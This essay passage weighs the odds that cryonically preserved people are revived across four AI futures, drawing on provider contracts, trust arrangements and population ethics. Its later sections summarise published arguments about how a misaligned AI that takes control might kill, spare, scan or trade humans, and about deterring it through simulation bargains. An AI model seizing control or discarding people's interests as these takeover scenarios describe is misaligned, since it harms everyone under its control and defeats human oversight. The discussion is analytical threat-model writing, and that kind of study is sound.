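*Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the fullest case for signing up despite these risks. The preservation company Nectome commissioned the essay, so it has a commercial purpose, but its author roughly shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about the dangers of AI. The essay considers four paths and concludes that preservation is worthwhile on nearly all of them.

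In scenario A, advanced AI comes soon and goes well, and preservation matters mainly for the old and the very ill, who might die just before the cures arrive. If the cures arrive a few years later than optimists expect, more people will face that risk. This is the essay's best argument, since scenario A accounts for most of the total in its illustration.

The second path is extinction, and the author concedes that preserved people would share everyone's fate. The author also says that anyone who could noticeably reduce the risk for the price of a preservation should do that instead, though hardly anyone can. The essay's remaining reasons for preservation concern life before extinction. Having a plan can make people calmer and more patient, and can encourage their friends to make one too. The author describes being less distressed when a family member goes to hospital. These benefits may be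 real, though other things bring peace of mind for less money. They would exist even if nobody were ever revived, so they aren't evidence about revival.

On the third path, AI slows down because it hits a limit or governments intervene. According to the essay, the case for preservation is "even easier to make" here, since people stay in charge and the usual arguments for paying to extend life apply. The illustration weakens that case, because although more people would die before a cure existed and so need preserving, each would have a 3.6 per cent chance of revival instead of 28 per cent.

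Nectome's method, which uses aldehyde fixation, could narrow that gap. According to the essay, fixed bodies can stay at temperatures found in nature, such as those of arctic permafrost, through power cuts, broken supply chains and the end of the company. If that doubled the chance of staying in storage through scenario D, from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of revival in D would double to 7.2 per cent. The total across all four scenarios would rise only from 12.6 to 13.5 per cent, because D contributes so little to it.

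The fourth path mixes the other three, such as a failed AI takeover that causes a war and then a ban on civilian AI. Storage that can survive neglect would help most on this path. The essay doesn't estimate how likely each path is or how likely revival would be on it. Without those estimates, it can show that preservation might help in many futures, but not that preservation is worth the price.

### How high the risk has to be

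If scenario B is more likely than the 20 per cent in the illustration, the added probability could come from the other three scenarios in proportion to their probabilities, or entirely from scenario A.

| Probability of B | Total, others scaled down | Total, all taken from A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| 60% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 3.1% | not possible |

Raising B from 20 to 60 per cent halves the estimated chance of revival to 6.3 per cent, if the other probabilities shrink in proportion. For someone with Kaufman's break-even point of about 3 per cent, extinction risk alone would reverse the decision only if B reached about 81 per cent. Only the most pessimistic individuals in this section give estimates of catastrophe that high, and practitioners put the chance of extinction from any cause at just 32 per cent.

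However, few people would become more worried in quite that way. Someone convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares usually concludes that a superintelligence they had expected to be friendly would kill them, not that AI is less likely to stall. The added probability of catastrophe then comes mainly from scenario A, and the choice reverses at about 54 per cent.

Someone very pessimistic about superintelligence might keep the illustration's 25 per cent for scenario D and assume a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies if superintelligence arrives. The probability of B would then be 71 per cent and the revival estimate 1.7 per cent. More than half of that estimate would come from futures where nobody builds superintelligence, so it would depend heavily on whether a vault can last a century.

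All these thresholds are also based on a value of 0.5 for q, the chance that the brain still holds enough information. For someone who accepts the physicians' median and has an even chance of reaching storage intact, q is 0.13 and the estimate starts at only 3.2 per cent. If the other scenarios are scaled down in proportion, signing up stops being worth the price once B rises from 20 to about 24 per cent.

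## Whether a future with aligned AI would revive preserved people

In scenario A of the illustration, superintelligence is aligned, the vault is probably still cold and a method of revival probably exists, but someone still has to decide to use it. The illustration gives that decision a probability of 0.7. Lowering it to 0.2 would cut the total from 12.6 to 4.5 per cent. Capability in A would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.26 to have the same effect, and superintelligence would then be slightly worse at revival than a century of ordinary research. Low willingness is easier to imagine than such low capability, and the median respondent in Hanson's polls expected it.

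### Whose wishes an aligned AI follows

An aligned AI should give some weight to preserved people's wish to come back if they count among those whose wishes it should follow. But many people would call an AI aligned if it obeyed its owners within the law, an elected government, or the combined wishes of everyone alive, and such an AI could ignore preserved people completely.

Preserved people could benefit even from an AI that gave them no weight. A company that sells its AI's services to anyone would sell them to a cryonics organisation, which would only have to want to revive the people it preserved and have the money and permission to do so. The outcome is harder to predict if AI follows the majority's wishes. A few thousand cryonicists would be a tiny share of any electorate, and most other voters might not care either way.

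Some people expect a society advanced enough to revive the dead to be morally advanced too. In *Cryonics*, the philosopher Daniel Story (2024) considers a version of this hope, that such a society wouldn't wake people into terrible lives, and answers that it might be true but nobody can be certain. Story also points out that the sympathetic organisations now looking after preserved people may not be in charge when revival becomes possible. This is more of a worry if the wait is long. If superintelligence arrives within ten years, many of the same staff could still be there.

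### What providers promise

Neither Alcor nor Tomorrow Biostasis promises to revive anyone. An undated version of Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* lists the procedures Alcor agrees to provide as preparation, cryopreservation and storage. Alcor does not warrant that it will ever be able to revive a member, and it limits its liability to what the member has paid or owes. It may transfer members to another organisation, whose good faith it doesn't guarantee. It warns that future laws may control whether revival is allowed.

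Tomorrow Biostasis' sample contract, *Support and research agreement*, includes future resuscitation in its definition of cryopreservation, depending on medical progress, but gives the customer "no contractual claim to the restoration of life". In *The Cryopreservation Guide*, Tomorrow.bio claims only that revival is more likely than after burial or cremation.

A careful lawyer would write similar disclaimers for any service that nobody yet knows how to perform, so the disclaimers are weak evidence about what either organisation would do if it could revive people.

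Alcor has made a stronger commitment through the Patient Care Trust, which pays for storage. It set up the trust in 1997 and made it irrevocable two years later. Once Alcor judges revival feasible, the trust must spend "whatever amounts of money are necessary" to revive people and reintroduce them to society, as long as this doesn't endanger the care of those still in storage. Alcor is also responsible for researching revival, carrying it out and training revived people until they can live independently.

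The duty to pay is hard to enforce because it begins only when Alcor decides that revival is feasible, and Alcor would also have the clearest standing to complain if it put off that decision. Preserved people are legally dead, so Alcor is the trust's beneficiary on their behalf.

Relatives provide some protection, since at least three of the five trustees must be related to a preserved person or have had a close personal involvement with one. However, Alcor can appoint temporary trustees if it finds no suitable relative. In Clearer Thinking's *Freezing to (not) death* (2021), Max Marty, who runs an online cryonics community, says that everyone on Alcor's board has also signed up for preservation. They presumably want reviving people to be customary before they need it themselves.

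This arrangement should work best if superintelligence arrives early. A woman whose husband enters storage in 2026 could easily be alive in 2040 to ask for his revival, and if medicine has cured ageing by then, she could still be alive to ask in 2140. After a century without such medicine, his closest living relatives might be great-grandchildren who never met him.

### Who pays

Alcor says in *Chemical Brain Preservation and Human Suspended Animation* that it sets money aside because it doesn't want to rely solely on the goodwill of future generations. In 2022, $115,000 of the $200,000 minimum for a whole body went to the Patient Care Trust, according to Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums*. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* reports that the minimum has since risen to $220,000. Alcor plans to pay for storage out of investment income and let the rest grow until it can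 fund revival.

Alcor's *Financial Questions* FAQ cites a 7 per cent annual return, after inflation, on shares in large US companies between 1950 and 2009. At that rate, the roughly $70,000 that the trust held for each preserved person in 2022 would grow to $2.1 million in fifty years, but only if none of it were spent on nitrogen and staff. If the fund grew by 2 per cent a year after those costs, it would reach about $188,000 in fifty years but only $85,000 in ten, so there would be little extra money for revival if superintelligence arrived early.

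Nobody knows whether $85,000 would be enough. Alcor argues that revival mostly involves processing information, which keeps getting cheaper, and that it could eventually cost less than storage. The trustees would then save money by reviving people, since the trust exists to pay for one or the other. (An organisation that cared only about money would save even more by letting the vault warm up.)

One practitioner in the survey by McKenzie and colleagues was less confident, and gave a 15 per cent chance that revival would stay "too expensive" for "so long that I am eventually forgotten". The practitioner was particularly worried that bad policy would keep energy costs high. In *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, Kaufman gave a 40 per cent chance that extracting a brain's information would be too expensive.

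In both cases the estimate had to cover futures without superintelligence. In scenario A, AI could do the skilled work that makes present medicine expensive, so 40 per cent looks too high. But even with cheap labour, energy and computing power wouldn't be free. If they had many other uses, even a rich society could regard revival as expensive.

Some cryonicists leave extra money for themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) describes trusts that hold a person's wealth until revival. Mark House, an estate lawyer in Arizona who works with Alcor, has had about 100 such clients and asks them to put in at least $500,000 so that fees don't drain the trust. Many US states limit a trust's life to 90 or 100 years, but Arizona allows 500 and Florida 1,000.

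Lawyers disagree about whether a revived person collecting money from a trust would legally be the person who set it up. House treats the revived person as legally a new person, partly because people can't be beneficiaries of their own trusts, and appoints a trust protector to decide whether a revival has happened. Peggy Hoyt, an estate planner in Florida, considers them the same person. She often arranges for the client's family or the cryonics facility to receive money before any revival, so that the trust has an active beneficiary.

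Hoyt's arrangement could give the people receiving the money a reason to leave the client frozen. Alcor's model trust lets the client promise Alcor a share of the assets on successful revival, which gives Alcor a reason to revive the client. Alcor acknowledges that a larger share would also be a greater temptation to try risky methods too soon. All these trusts depend on courts still enforcing today's property rights after the AI transition.

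### Why strangers might help

If revival becomes cheap, leaving a preserved person in storage begins to resemble walking past someone unconscious in the street. A duty of rescue is usually limited by the burden on the rescuer, which could be small in scenario A. The benefit to the preserved person could also be enormous. Story reports that the bioethicist David Shaw compares cryonics to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth a bet, because technology might extend a revived life indefinitely. Shaw is discussing whether to sign up, but a rescuer who accepts his argument has just as much reason to think that a preserved person has a great deal to gain.

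Alcor expects attitudes to change quickly after the first few revivals. People would then see everyone else in storage as patients awaiting treatment, and an organisation that delayed without good reason might face lawsuits or even charges of unlawful imprisonment. This seems plausible, but someone would have to perform the first revivals while most people still think of the preserved as corpses.

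Historical interest could motivate the first revivals. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* imagines future people begging those alive today to save everyone they can, because no number of books can capture what it was like to grow up without electricity or to lose a brother in the Second World War. Marty similarly argues that scientists today would certainly want to revive a well-off person frozen around 1800 if they could.

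People in a future with aligned AI would probably revive preserved people, but their curiosity may not last. One commenter on Kaufman's post noted that each brain becomes less interesting as more people from the same period are preserved, and couldn't imagine anyone running an emulation for longer than it takes "to have a few conversations". A superintelligence might not need the conversations if it could read memories from a scan. Historians would then have a good reason to keep and study the brains of people from the 2020s, but much less reason to give all of them new lives.

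### Law and consent

A preserved person has no legal standing today. Alcor requires members to donate their remains as an anatomical gift, and Tomorrow Biostasis takes over what German law calls care of the dead. Someone who deliberately thawed preserved people might face charges for interfering with remains, but probably not for murder.

Courts and legislatures could change the legal status of preserved people. Alcor's trust agreement already provides for them becoming "legally alive", in which case Alcor would act for them until they woke. According to Bloomberg Government, estate planners are also considering the implications of a 2024 Alabama Supreme Court ruling that frozen embryos are children under the state's wrongful death law. The ruling suggests that a court can protect a frozen human being that isn't conscious, although embryos, unlike preserved people, have never been declared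 dead.

Legal changes could also delay or prevent revival. Practitioners told McKenzie and colleagues that they worried about governments seizing an organisation's assets, regulators shutting it down, and legal restrictions on whole brain emulation. Kaufman estimated a 10 per cent chance that running people in simulation would be illegal. A well-governed society might ban this for good reasons, such as preventing people from copying or abusing emulated minds. In scenario A, a ban might only delay revival, because a superintelligence could also develop biological repair. But if emulation were the only method that worked, a ban would rule out revival.

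Whether an aligned AI would revive someone may also depend on consent. A preserved person signed the papers and arranged the money, which is better evidence of consent than doctors usually have when they treat an unconscious stranger. It is less clear what they agreed to. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of cryonicists felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. An AI that cared about consent might refuse to emulate anyone who had left no instructions about emulation, and wait until it could repair the original brain.

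Members can set conditions for their revival in advance, but these can end up preventing it. Marty's contract asks Alcor to wait until it has successfully revived a certain number of people whose preservation was about as good as his. This is sensible for one person, but if everyone had the same clause, nobody could be revived first. Marty accepts that some people may never be revived because their conditions are unlikely to be met.

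Preserved people also can't say whether they would like the particular future they would wake up in until someone wakes them, and some might not like it. For most, though, their signed request seems a good enough reason to wake them and ask.

### Making new people instead

A rich and kind society might still decide that its resources would do more good elsewhere. On the total view in population ethics, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If a new person and a revived person would be equally happy, the total view implies that it is better to choose whichever takes fewer resources, and making a new person probably takes fewer than repairing a damaged brain.

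Reviving a preserved person may cost only slightly more than creating someone new, because the society would have to support either of them for life. If each lived for the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, revival cost as much as ten years of support, and creating someone cost nothing, revival would be only 0.7 per cent more expensive overall. A promise to the dead or a widow's wish to see her husband again could easily outweigh that difference, even for someone who otherwise accepts the total view.

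A more serious problem is that designers might create minds that get far more happiness out of the same resources. If a new mind were twice as happy with those resources, the total view would clearly favour making it. But the total view would also favour letting living people die and replacing them with happier minds, and an AI that does what living people want would be very unlikely to agree to that. Once a society protects its existing members from replacement, it still has to decide whether preserved people get the same protection.

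Person-affecting views, like the one in Bostrom's paper, support protecting preserved people because, on these views, existing people have a claim to help that merely possible people lack.

Whether a preserved person counts as existing depends partly on what death is. By Merkle's information-theoretic criterion, someone whose brain still holds enough information hasn't died, so reviving them is a rescue. If death happens when the heart stops for good, or when a doctor declares it, preserved people no longer exist, and a view that counts only people now alive would exclude them.

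It would be odd to exclude preserved people along with possible people. Possible people are ignored because nobody misses out if they are never created, but a preserved person has already lived, asked to come back, and would be the one who benefits. A person-affecting view can count everyone who exists at some time regardless of what the society decides, which includes preserved people but not the new people it might create instead.

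Whether preserved people would be revived also depends on the method. If an emulation is only a copy, running it creates a new person with the preserved person's memories, so the preserved person's claim to be revived is no reason to run it. Most practitioners lean towards counting emulation as revival, but the living people who decide might disagree.

Even if preserved people had a strong claim to revival, it would be easy to postpone. They feel no pain and lose nothing by waiting another year if the vault is secure, so almost any other need could come first. Suppose there were a 10 per cent chance in each decade that someone decided to revive them. In a perfectly secure vault, they would have a 65 per cent chance of revival within a century, and would almost certainly be revived eventually. If the vault had a 1 per cent risk of failure each year, their chance of ever being revived would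 be only about 50 per cent.

### Estimates of willingness

The table puts several published views into scenario A and leaves the rest of the illustration unchanged. Harris's figures combine the chances that revival is affordable and that society permits it, while Kaufman's combine interest, cost and legality. None of these people was asked specifically about aligned superintelligence, and their wording differs, so the comparison is rough.

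| Source of the estimate | Willingness in A | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's own view | 0.90 | 15.8% |
| Harris, optimistic | 0.76 | 13.5% |
| The illustration | 0.70 | 12.6% |
| Kaufman, leaving out cost | 0.57 | 10.4% |
| Harris, pessimistic | 0.43 | 8.1% |
| Kaufman | 0.32 | 6.5% |
| Median answer in Hanson's polls | 0.19 | 4.3% |

The lowest figure probably underestimates the chance in scenario A. The poll was about what a civilisation would choose, but a single organisation with enough money and a method could revive people if nobody stopped it. Alcor's trust is partly meant to ensure that such an organisation exists. A figure above 0.9 is also hard to defend, because a single law could stop every organisation.

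Most well-preserved people would depend on the same laws, the same few organisations and the same public attitudes, so a society is more likely to revive nearly everyone it can, or hardly anyone, than a proportion in between. A willingness estimate of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that seven in ten of them would be revived.

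## Whether a misaligned AI would keep or revive them

In scenario C, a misaligned AI takes control and keeps some people or remains. This scenario adds only a third of a percentage point to the total in the illustration, partly because willingness to revive anyone is set at 0.1. The practitioner in the survey by McKenzie and colleagues who expected "AI dominance" without revival would presumably put that willingness near zero. The usual reason for that view is that an AI indifferent to people will use the things they depend on for something else. Several writers have suggested exceptions, but nearly all of them were considering living people.

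### Why indifference would be enough

Soares set out the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). An AI can do more of whatever it is trying to do if it has more energy and matter. Living things contain energy, and if the AI encloses the Sun to collect its output, the Earth freezes. People who have built one superintelligence might build a second that could threaten the first, so the AI has a reason to remove them even if it has no use for their atoms.

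Some of the reasons a misaligned AI might kill people don't apply to those in cryonic storage. Preserved people can't build a rival AI, and a frozen Earth would do little harm to someone already stored at −196 °C. A heated Earth would harm them, however, and Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) mentions boiling oceans as a possible side effect of an AI expanding its industry as fast as it can.

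An AI that killed a cryonics facility's staff or cut off their supplies, and then ignored the building, would also destroy everyone stored inside. According to a comment under Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), a storage vessel loses about 1 per cent of its liquid nitrogen a day, so one that nobody refilled would be dry in a little over three months. Chemically fixed brains in preservative fluid should last longer. An AI with a motive to keep the other patients would have to act on it within weeks.

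### Keeping, scanning and running

An AI with such a motive could keep the remains cold, or scan them (probably destroying the tissue) and store the record, without reviving anyone. It could also revive the person to consciousness, either in a repaired body or as an emulation.

For people who accept that someone rebuilt from a record is the original, a complete scan is as good as a stored brain and easier to maintain because it needs no nitrogen. In the illustration, k is the chance that the person is still stored, either as a brain or as a scan, and w is the chance that someone then runs them.

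Discussions of whether humanity would survive a takeover tend not to distinguish between these acts. One commenter on Soares's post doesn't count it as killing if the AI cryopreserves everyone's brains and revives them later. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that an AI could hold humans as paused emulations and never start them, which is effectively death. Greenblatt agreed, but thought emulations would take so few resources to run that an AI with any motive to run them would do so. A high estimate of human survival may therefore include futures in which everyone now alive has been preserved.

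### Slight concern for humans

In a reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on preserving nature or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI with an equally weak preference for human survival might let people live.

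Greenblatt similarly argues that keeping people alive would mainly delay the AI while it builds shelters and moves people into them, which would probably take less than a month. Because the universe is expanding, any delay puts some distant matter out of reach, though Nesov estimates the loss at only about one galaxy every few years. Greenblatt estimates the total loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could ever use, or perhaps a trillionth if it keeps people only as emulations.

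Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because doing so would require giving up very little. The Earth takes up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, yet Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, though he could if he wanted to. In Yudkowsky's view, whether an AI would spare Earth likewise depends almost entirely on whether its goals give it a reason to.

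Christiano and Greenblatt could accept this, since their argument also needs the AI to care a little. Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano thinks preferences form in messy ways, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that makes total indifference a safe prediction. In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 35 per cent chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive.

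Even an AI that cared slightly about humans might not act on it. One of Greenblatt's critics gave the example of valuing peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and so buying only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise value a world with humans in it but value one more galaxy much more. Greenblatt replied that some kinds of caring do lead to small sacrifices, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. That is probably true of people, but it is much less clear that AI would inherit this kind of caring.

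If an AI decided whom to keep only by the effort required, preserved people would be safer than the living. They need no food or shelter, and an AI could move a few hundred of them far more quickly than eight billion living people. But an AI that cared about the living might not care about the preserved. One commenter on Soares's post expects AIs that learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of existing beings but not to want to create more humans. Such an AI would help preserved people only if it thought they still existed, and most people whose writing it learned from would call them dead. It might also respect their boundaries by leaving the vault alone, which would let the nitrogen run out.

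An AI that liked having humans around would have little reason to repair preserved ones, because it could make new humans or something that only resembled them. Soares expects that an AI that cared about something roughly human would build an optimised imitation. An AI's slight concern for humans is therefore a much stronger reason to expect living people to survive than to expect preserved people to be revived.

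### Preserved brains as data

An AI might keep preserved people because it found them informative. One critic complained that Soares had left out the value of humans "for trade and science", and some advocates of cryonics hope that an AI would want to study its own history or the minds that evolution produces. Each brain holds memories that exist nowhere else, and storing them would take few resources.

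A misaligned AI would have reason to keep or revive preserved people for information only if it had questions it couldn't answer more easily in another way. After a takeover, it could scan billions of living brains, which wouldn't have the damage that preservation causes. Older living people would also remember much of the same period as the preserved people. The preserved brains would be a rare source of data only if the AI had let nearly everyone else die unscanned, which is unlikely if it valued such data.

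The AI might also get what it wanted from the scan alone. Neuroscientists are divided over whether a static snapshot of a brain is enough to read a specific memory. If it is, an AI could learn what a preserved person knew without reviving them. If it isn't, the AI might have to emulate the person, but it would choose the conditions and could stop when it had learned enough.

A commenter on Nesov's post offered an example that counts against Yudkowsky's analogy. Jeff Bezos, another billionaire, paid to raise Apollo 11's rocket engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The commenter suggested that humans might similarly get storage space for their brain scans. The example shows that very rich people sometimes spend money on old things of no practical use, but it is hardly encouraging, because they decide what to save and what to do with it. Museums preserve old engines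 without launching them again, and an AI might likewise keep brain scans without reviving anyone.

### Selling people to other civilisations

Yudkowsky also argues that humans can't rely on trade to get an AI to spare them. Comparative advantage means that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it doesn't guarantee that each earns enough to live on. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Preserved people can't work at all, so trade could save them only if someone else traded for them.

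Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, though he considers this a side issue. The AI would have to expect to meet a civilisation that valued humans, could pay, and was too strong to rob. Until then it would only need to store the data. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that digital storage would suit the AI best, since it could rebuild people later if a buyer wanted them alive. Some buyers might pay more for an untouched copy than for people who had lived in poor conditions for millions of years.

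The treatment of humans after a sale would depend on the buyer. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something as bad as killing them. The critic thought aliens could want so many different things that their wishes were unlikely to match those of the people they bought, and suggested that they might respect human choices about as much as people respect those of trees. Greenblatt's view seems reasonable for buyers who pay because they care about humans, but less convincing for collectors and researchers.

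Buyers who cared about humans might want all of them, including the preserved. Other buyers would probably be content with scans of the living, which would be more plentiful and less damaged. Trade therefore leads to a preserved person's revival only if an AI saves them along with everyone else, a suitable buyer appears, and that buyer decides to revive them.

A related argument doesn't need aliens within reach. Suppose people in another world, where AI went well, simulate AIs that believe they have just taken over, and reward the ones that spare their humans. An AI that really had taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might spare people for the possible reward, since doing so would use few of its resources. David Matolcsi defends arguments of this kind in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) and traces them to a 2007 message-board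 post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom later discussed the idea as "anthropic capture".

A commenter on Greenblatt's post compared such bargains to Pascal's wager, in which many possible gods might want different things. Other simulators might likewise reward an AI for doing something else. Greenblatt gave about a 75 per cent chance that trade, with or without contact, would give an AI enough reason to keep humans alive, provided that the AI cared about deals without contact and that nobody offered more for another outcome. Those are big assumptions. The bargain would also probably concern living people, so an AI could pass a test of how it treated them and still let cryonics patients thaw, unless the test included those patients.

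### Permanent disempowerment

Nesov thinks the most likely result of present AI development is that humanity survives but never regains control. People would have a tiny share of the universe's resources and could live very well on it, but could never obtain much more. Nesov assumes that AIs will be at least minimally aligned and will care about humanity roughly as people might care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People wouldn't want such a civilisation to die out if they could save it safely and with few resources. He thinks training on human writing might produce this much concern.

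AIs of this kind would have no practical use for humans. Nesov thinks this would protect them, because farm animals suffer as a side effect of being useful. An AI that kept humans only for their own sake would have no such reason to treat them badly.

This is probably the best version of scenario C for preserved people, because the AI wouldn't have to want to revive them. According to Greenblatt, giving humanity an entire star would take almost none of the AIs' long-run resources. Living people with a star's worth of energy could revive their relatives themselves, if the vault survived the takeover and the AI let them use the technology. The decision would depend on much the same families, organisations and laws as in scenario A, so willingness might be close to the 0.7 used there.

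Nesov's argument, however, gives more reason to expect humanity to survive than to expect particular people to. If sparing the Earth slowed the AI down, the option that used the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone and rebuild them later. Nesov adds that a superintelligence willing to devote even fewer resources to humanity could skip this step and restart it from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as the first human society. He acknowledges that this would kill everyone now alive. It also wouldn't bring back cryonically preserved people, since their DNA doesn't contain their memories.

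One critic called the outcome fragile, arguing that humanity would die out if AIs valued humans a little less, and that AIs would share power if they valued humans a little more. But giving humans anything from a trillionth to a few per cent of the resources would leave humanity alive and powerless, so the range is wider than the objection suggests. Another critic asked why AIs that learned from human data would treat weaker groups better than humans have treated indigenous peoples and other species. Nesov answers that preserving humanity would take unusually few resources, but concedes that this helps only if the AIs care at all.

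### How much scenario C adds

The arguments about data and trade mostly give an AI reasons to keep or scan preserved people, so they support a higher k more than a higher w. Disempowerment supports a higher w. If a third of scenario C were the kind Nesov describes, with w at 0.7, and w were zero in the rest, the average w would be 0.23. The illustration's 0.1 may therefore be somewhat low, but using 0.23 instead would raise the total only from 12.6 to 13.0 per cent.

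The table first varies willingness in C, then the probabilities of the scenarios. Greenblatt originally estimated a 25 per cent chance of human extinction if misaligned AI takes over, so the third row gives B a quarter of the illustration's combined 35 per cent for B and C, and gives C the rest. Nesov roughly estimates a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance that humanity gets a significant share of the universe. The last two rows therefore give B 20 per cent, A 2 per cent and C the remaining 78 per cent. They leave out D because Nesov is discussing futures in which advanced AI arrives soon.

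| Probabilities | Willingness in C | Added by C | Total | Share of revivals that happen in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 0.1 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 3% |
| The illustration | 0.5 | 1.7% | 13.9% | 12% |
| Greenblatt's chance of extinction | 0.5 | 3.0% | 15.2% | 19% |
| Nesov's odds | 0.1 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 76% |
| Nesov's odds | 0.5 | 8.8% | 9.3% | 94% |

With the illustration's probabilities, raising willingness from 0.1 to 0.5 adds only 1.35 percentage points to the chance of revival. Even certain willingness would raise that chance only to 15.6 per cent, because C has a probability of 15 per cent and half the people in it are lost before anyone could revive them. But the increase from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the share of revivals that happen under a misaligned AI from about one in 37 to one in eight. Willingness therefore matters much more for the kind of life a revived person can expect,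 which could range from comfortable powerlessness to life as an experimental subject.

For someone with Nesov's odds, nearly all of the revival estimate depends on willingness in scenario C. If surviving humans kept the vault as safe as in scenario A and were as willing to open it, the total would be about 23 per cent, higher than in the illustration, even though people had permanently lost control of the future.

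## The risk that revival is worse than staying dead

Revivals in scenario C contribute a third of a percentage point to the illustration's total, and some of the people revived could have lives worse than death. If such outcomes are likely enough or bad enough, a high revival estimate could be a reason to choose cremation.

### Ettinger's wager

Ettinger's original argument required only that the chance of revival be above zero. "With bad luck, the frozen people will simply remain dead," he wrote in 1964, in a passage that Story quotes, as they would have in the grave. With good luck, they would wake to a far longer life. He answered doubters by saying that people who disliked the future could kill themselves or "climb back into the freezer".

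Game theorists call an option weakly dominant if it does at least as well as the alternative whatever happens, and better in at least one case. Preservation is weakly dominant if the only possible outcomes are staying dead and waking to a good life, and the price is small enough to ignore. Buben (2023), in *Dying to Live*, restates the argument as the "Cryonic Wager", a name that comes from Shaw, and admits that revival isn't very likely.

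### Trap situations

Story's objection is that the wager leaves out an outcome. It goes like this:

1. A person is in a trap situation if their life has permanently stopped being worth living and they cannot end it.
2. Being in a trap situation can be worse than being dead.
3. Preserved people have little control over who revives them or into what conditions, so they might wake in one.
4. People who stay dead cannot.
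5. So preservation could leave someone worse off than burial, which means that it is neither free of risk nor weakly dominant.

Trap situations already exist. Story cites people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression, and prisoners whose captors are slowly torturing them to death. The second step is also fairly safe, since all the main philosophical accounts of why death is bad allow that some lives are worse than death.

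The third step needs cases that could really happen, and Story offers two. In one, future humans or a superintelligent AI revive someone, keep them alive and study them in agonising ways, because a person from the past is a rare source of information about it. In the other, a technology company owns a virtual world that runs minds at 10,000 times normal speed. An uploaded person finds life there unbearably tedious, but the company prevents residents from ending their lives because it profits from them. If the company maintains that world for 50 years, the person experiences 500,000 years of tedium.

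In a 2022 version of the argument, Story added two cases in which no one intends harm. A preserved person might wake with severe dementia, and advanced medicine might then keep them alive in that state for centuries. Or they might be unable to adjust to a society that forbids suicide and can enforce the ban.

Story doesn't count every imaginable horror toward this risk. It is logically possible that everyone lives in a simulation whose makers punish cryonicists with billions of years of agony, but no evidence supports it. A botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain and confusion before a final death is hardly worse than no revival. Suicide, Ettinger's way out of a bad revival, can fail even people who are free to choose it, because a deeply miserable person might still be unable to face it.

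The possibility that revival is worse than staying dead refutes the claim that preservation carries no risk, even without an estimate of how likely that outcome is. It also weakens a popular reason for dismissing low revival estimates, which is that any chance above zero is worth taking. That would hold if staying dead were the worst outcome, but if revival could be worse, the size of the chance matters. Shaw's point that technology might extend a revived life indefinitely doesn't restore the wager, because the same technology might also prolong a terrible life that the person can't escape.

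Story leaves open whether preservation is a *bad* bet. The 2022 version went further and called refusing preservation "arguably the safer and better option" while the odds are unknown. Refusing is certainly safer, but people often take worthwhile risks with unknown odds, such as emigrating or marrying. Showing that refusing is also better would require some estimate of how likely the traps are and how bad they would be.

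Story separately objects that revival would probably be a transformative experience, one that teaches people something they couldn't have known beforehand and changes what they want. Having a first child is the standard example. Someone living in 400 BCE couldn't have judged whether life in the present-day United States would suit them, and people today are in much the same position regarding the distant future. Story argues only that nobody can confidently call the future good for them in advance, not that it would be unpleasant. A person could still choose preservation out of curiosity, as many cryonicists apparently do.

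This argument is weaker if superintelligence arrives within ten years and revives people whose friends are still alive, though a decade of superintelligence could change a great deal. It also weakens the hope of a good revival more than the fear of a bad one, because nobody knows what they would enjoy in the year 2300, but they can be fairly sure they wouldn't enjoy agony.

### Who controls the computer

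Tena Thau, in *Cryonics for all?* (2020), argues for government policies to promote cryonics and asks whether governments should subsidise, encourage or even require it. Thau thinks the most serious objection is that revivers might inflict suffering on the people they bring back. Someone who chooses to sign up has at least accepted that risk, but a government that required cryonics would impose the risk on people who had not.

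How well a revived person could resist a captor depends on the method of revival. Someone with a repaired body can run away or refuse food unless the captor stops them, but an emulation can do neither. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, discusses Anders Sandberg's warning that an emulated mind "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system" that runs it. Someone could also copy the mind without its knowledge.

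Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. A person is vulnerable to someone else if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from that other person, who is free to withhold it. A trapped emulation needs a way to end its life, and only whoever runs the computer can provide one.

People are less vulnerable if several independent people could supply what they lack, or if rules limit those people's freedom to refuse. Chomanski therefore thinks that competing institutions would protect emulations better than one central authority. Competition could help in scenarios A and D, where an unhappy emulation might move to another operator if the law gave it the right to leave. It would do little in scenario C, where one AI may control every computer. Competition also gives more people access to emulations, and one cruel operator with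 a stolen copy is enough to trap that copy.

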